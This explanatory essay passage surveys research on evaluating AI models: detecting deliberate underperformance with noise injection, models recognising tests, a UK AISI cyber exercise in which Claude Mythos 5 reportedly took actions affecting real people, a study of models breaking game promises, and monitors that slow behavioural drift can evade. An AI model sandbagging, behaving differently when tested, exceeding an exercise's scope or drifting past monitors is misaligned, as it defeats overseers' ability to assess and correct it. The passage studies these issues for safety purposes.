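The six-shade model also needs accurate information about which cards the evaluator can tell apart. If it wrongly treats cards 2 and 3 as identical to the evaluator, it may answer card 3 with card 1 and fail. But the evaluator still can't conclude that the model is hiding anything, since an honest model that confused those cards could make the same mistake. Behaviour reveals concealment only if the evaluator knows something about how honest models behave, which is the null hypothesis problem again. F2Pool's timestamps exposed it because anyone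 could calculate how often honest blocks should have a nine-second gap. Evaluators would need to know just as reliably which mistakes genuinely weak models make. A model imitating a weaker one would then have to reproduce those mistakes as well as the overall score.

These limits apply to a model that stays the same throughout the tests, but testers with access to a model's internal numbers can also change them. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to these numbers. Models doing their best got worse as the noise increased, while models underperforming on purpose unexpectedly improved. Tice and colleagues think the noise probably disrupted the underperformance while leaving some of the models' ability intact. They warn that the pattern may be weaker on harder tests.

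### What current evidence supports

The theorems show what a model could do, without showing that any model does it. Santos-Grueiro explicitly makes no claim to detect deceptive intent.

Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic has also found signs of this in some of its own audits. It chose its main case studies from runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

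The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating it unchanged can't show which is correct. Testers would have to vary how easily models can recognise it.

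Misbehaviour in a test is not evidence of concealment. Anthropic reviewed other incidents during cybersecurity tests and found that its models had never tried to hide what they did. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the kind that Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

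METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

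An argument that relies on the models' limited capabilities faces Mahran's problem again, because behavioural tests alone can't establish that a model lacks an ability. The argument is stronger if the models also failed at tasks where training rewarded success, since deliberately failing those tasks would have lowered their scores.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

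### Promises that models break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models break promises when they would gain by it. They gave each model the rules of a game and every player's public promise, including its own. The model then chose its move in private. In one game, three players each have five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. If all three promise to contribute everything and do so, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one breaks the promise and contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

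Across six games, nine models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38% when their gain would come at the group's expense.

These rates show that models readily break stated commitments in such games, but it is unclear how far this extends to other settings. The researchers assigned the promises, told the models to maximise their payout and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues think models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but they did not test this. The wording of the instructions may also matter a great deal. In Dianat and Freer's experiment, human sellers took much more from buyers when the instructions didn't mention the rule the sellers were breaking.

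The study doesn't test concealment. The researchers could see every promise and every move, and the models had nothing to gain from hiding a broken promise. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models pursued a higher payoff without reflection. But the instructions asked for only brief reasoning, so a failure to mention the broken promise is weak evidence about how the models decided.

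### Monitoring a group of agents over time

Test results can go out of date when agents keep learning from their surroundings and from one another. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a method factories use to monitor production. A monitoring program regularly sends every agent in a group the same questions. It condenses the differences between their answers into one number and raises an alarm if that number moves too far from its past average.

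It is hard to decide which part of an agent's past behaviour a monitor should use for comparison. In the simulations, agents exchanged information about a changing world. A monitor that compared them with a fixed early period repeatedly raised false alarms when the agents were only learning. A monitor that compared them with their recent behaviour avoided most of these false alarms and could still detect an agent that suddenly began to give bad answers. But if the agent's answers worsened gradually, the monitor's standard of normal behaviour changed with them. The monitor raised fewer alarms, while the other agents' answers slowly became less accurate and did not recover.

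Helm and colleagues prove that an adaptive monitor can miss a sufficiently slow change, up to a limit that depends on the system. They conjecture that any monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow harmful changes. Both of their monitors define normal behaviour by what the agents did before. Some questions in the simulations had answers that never changed, and ordinary learning shouldn't make agents worse at answering them. Checking the agents' accuracy on these questions would give the monitor a fixed standard, provided the agents answer the monitor's questions the same way they answer anyone else's.
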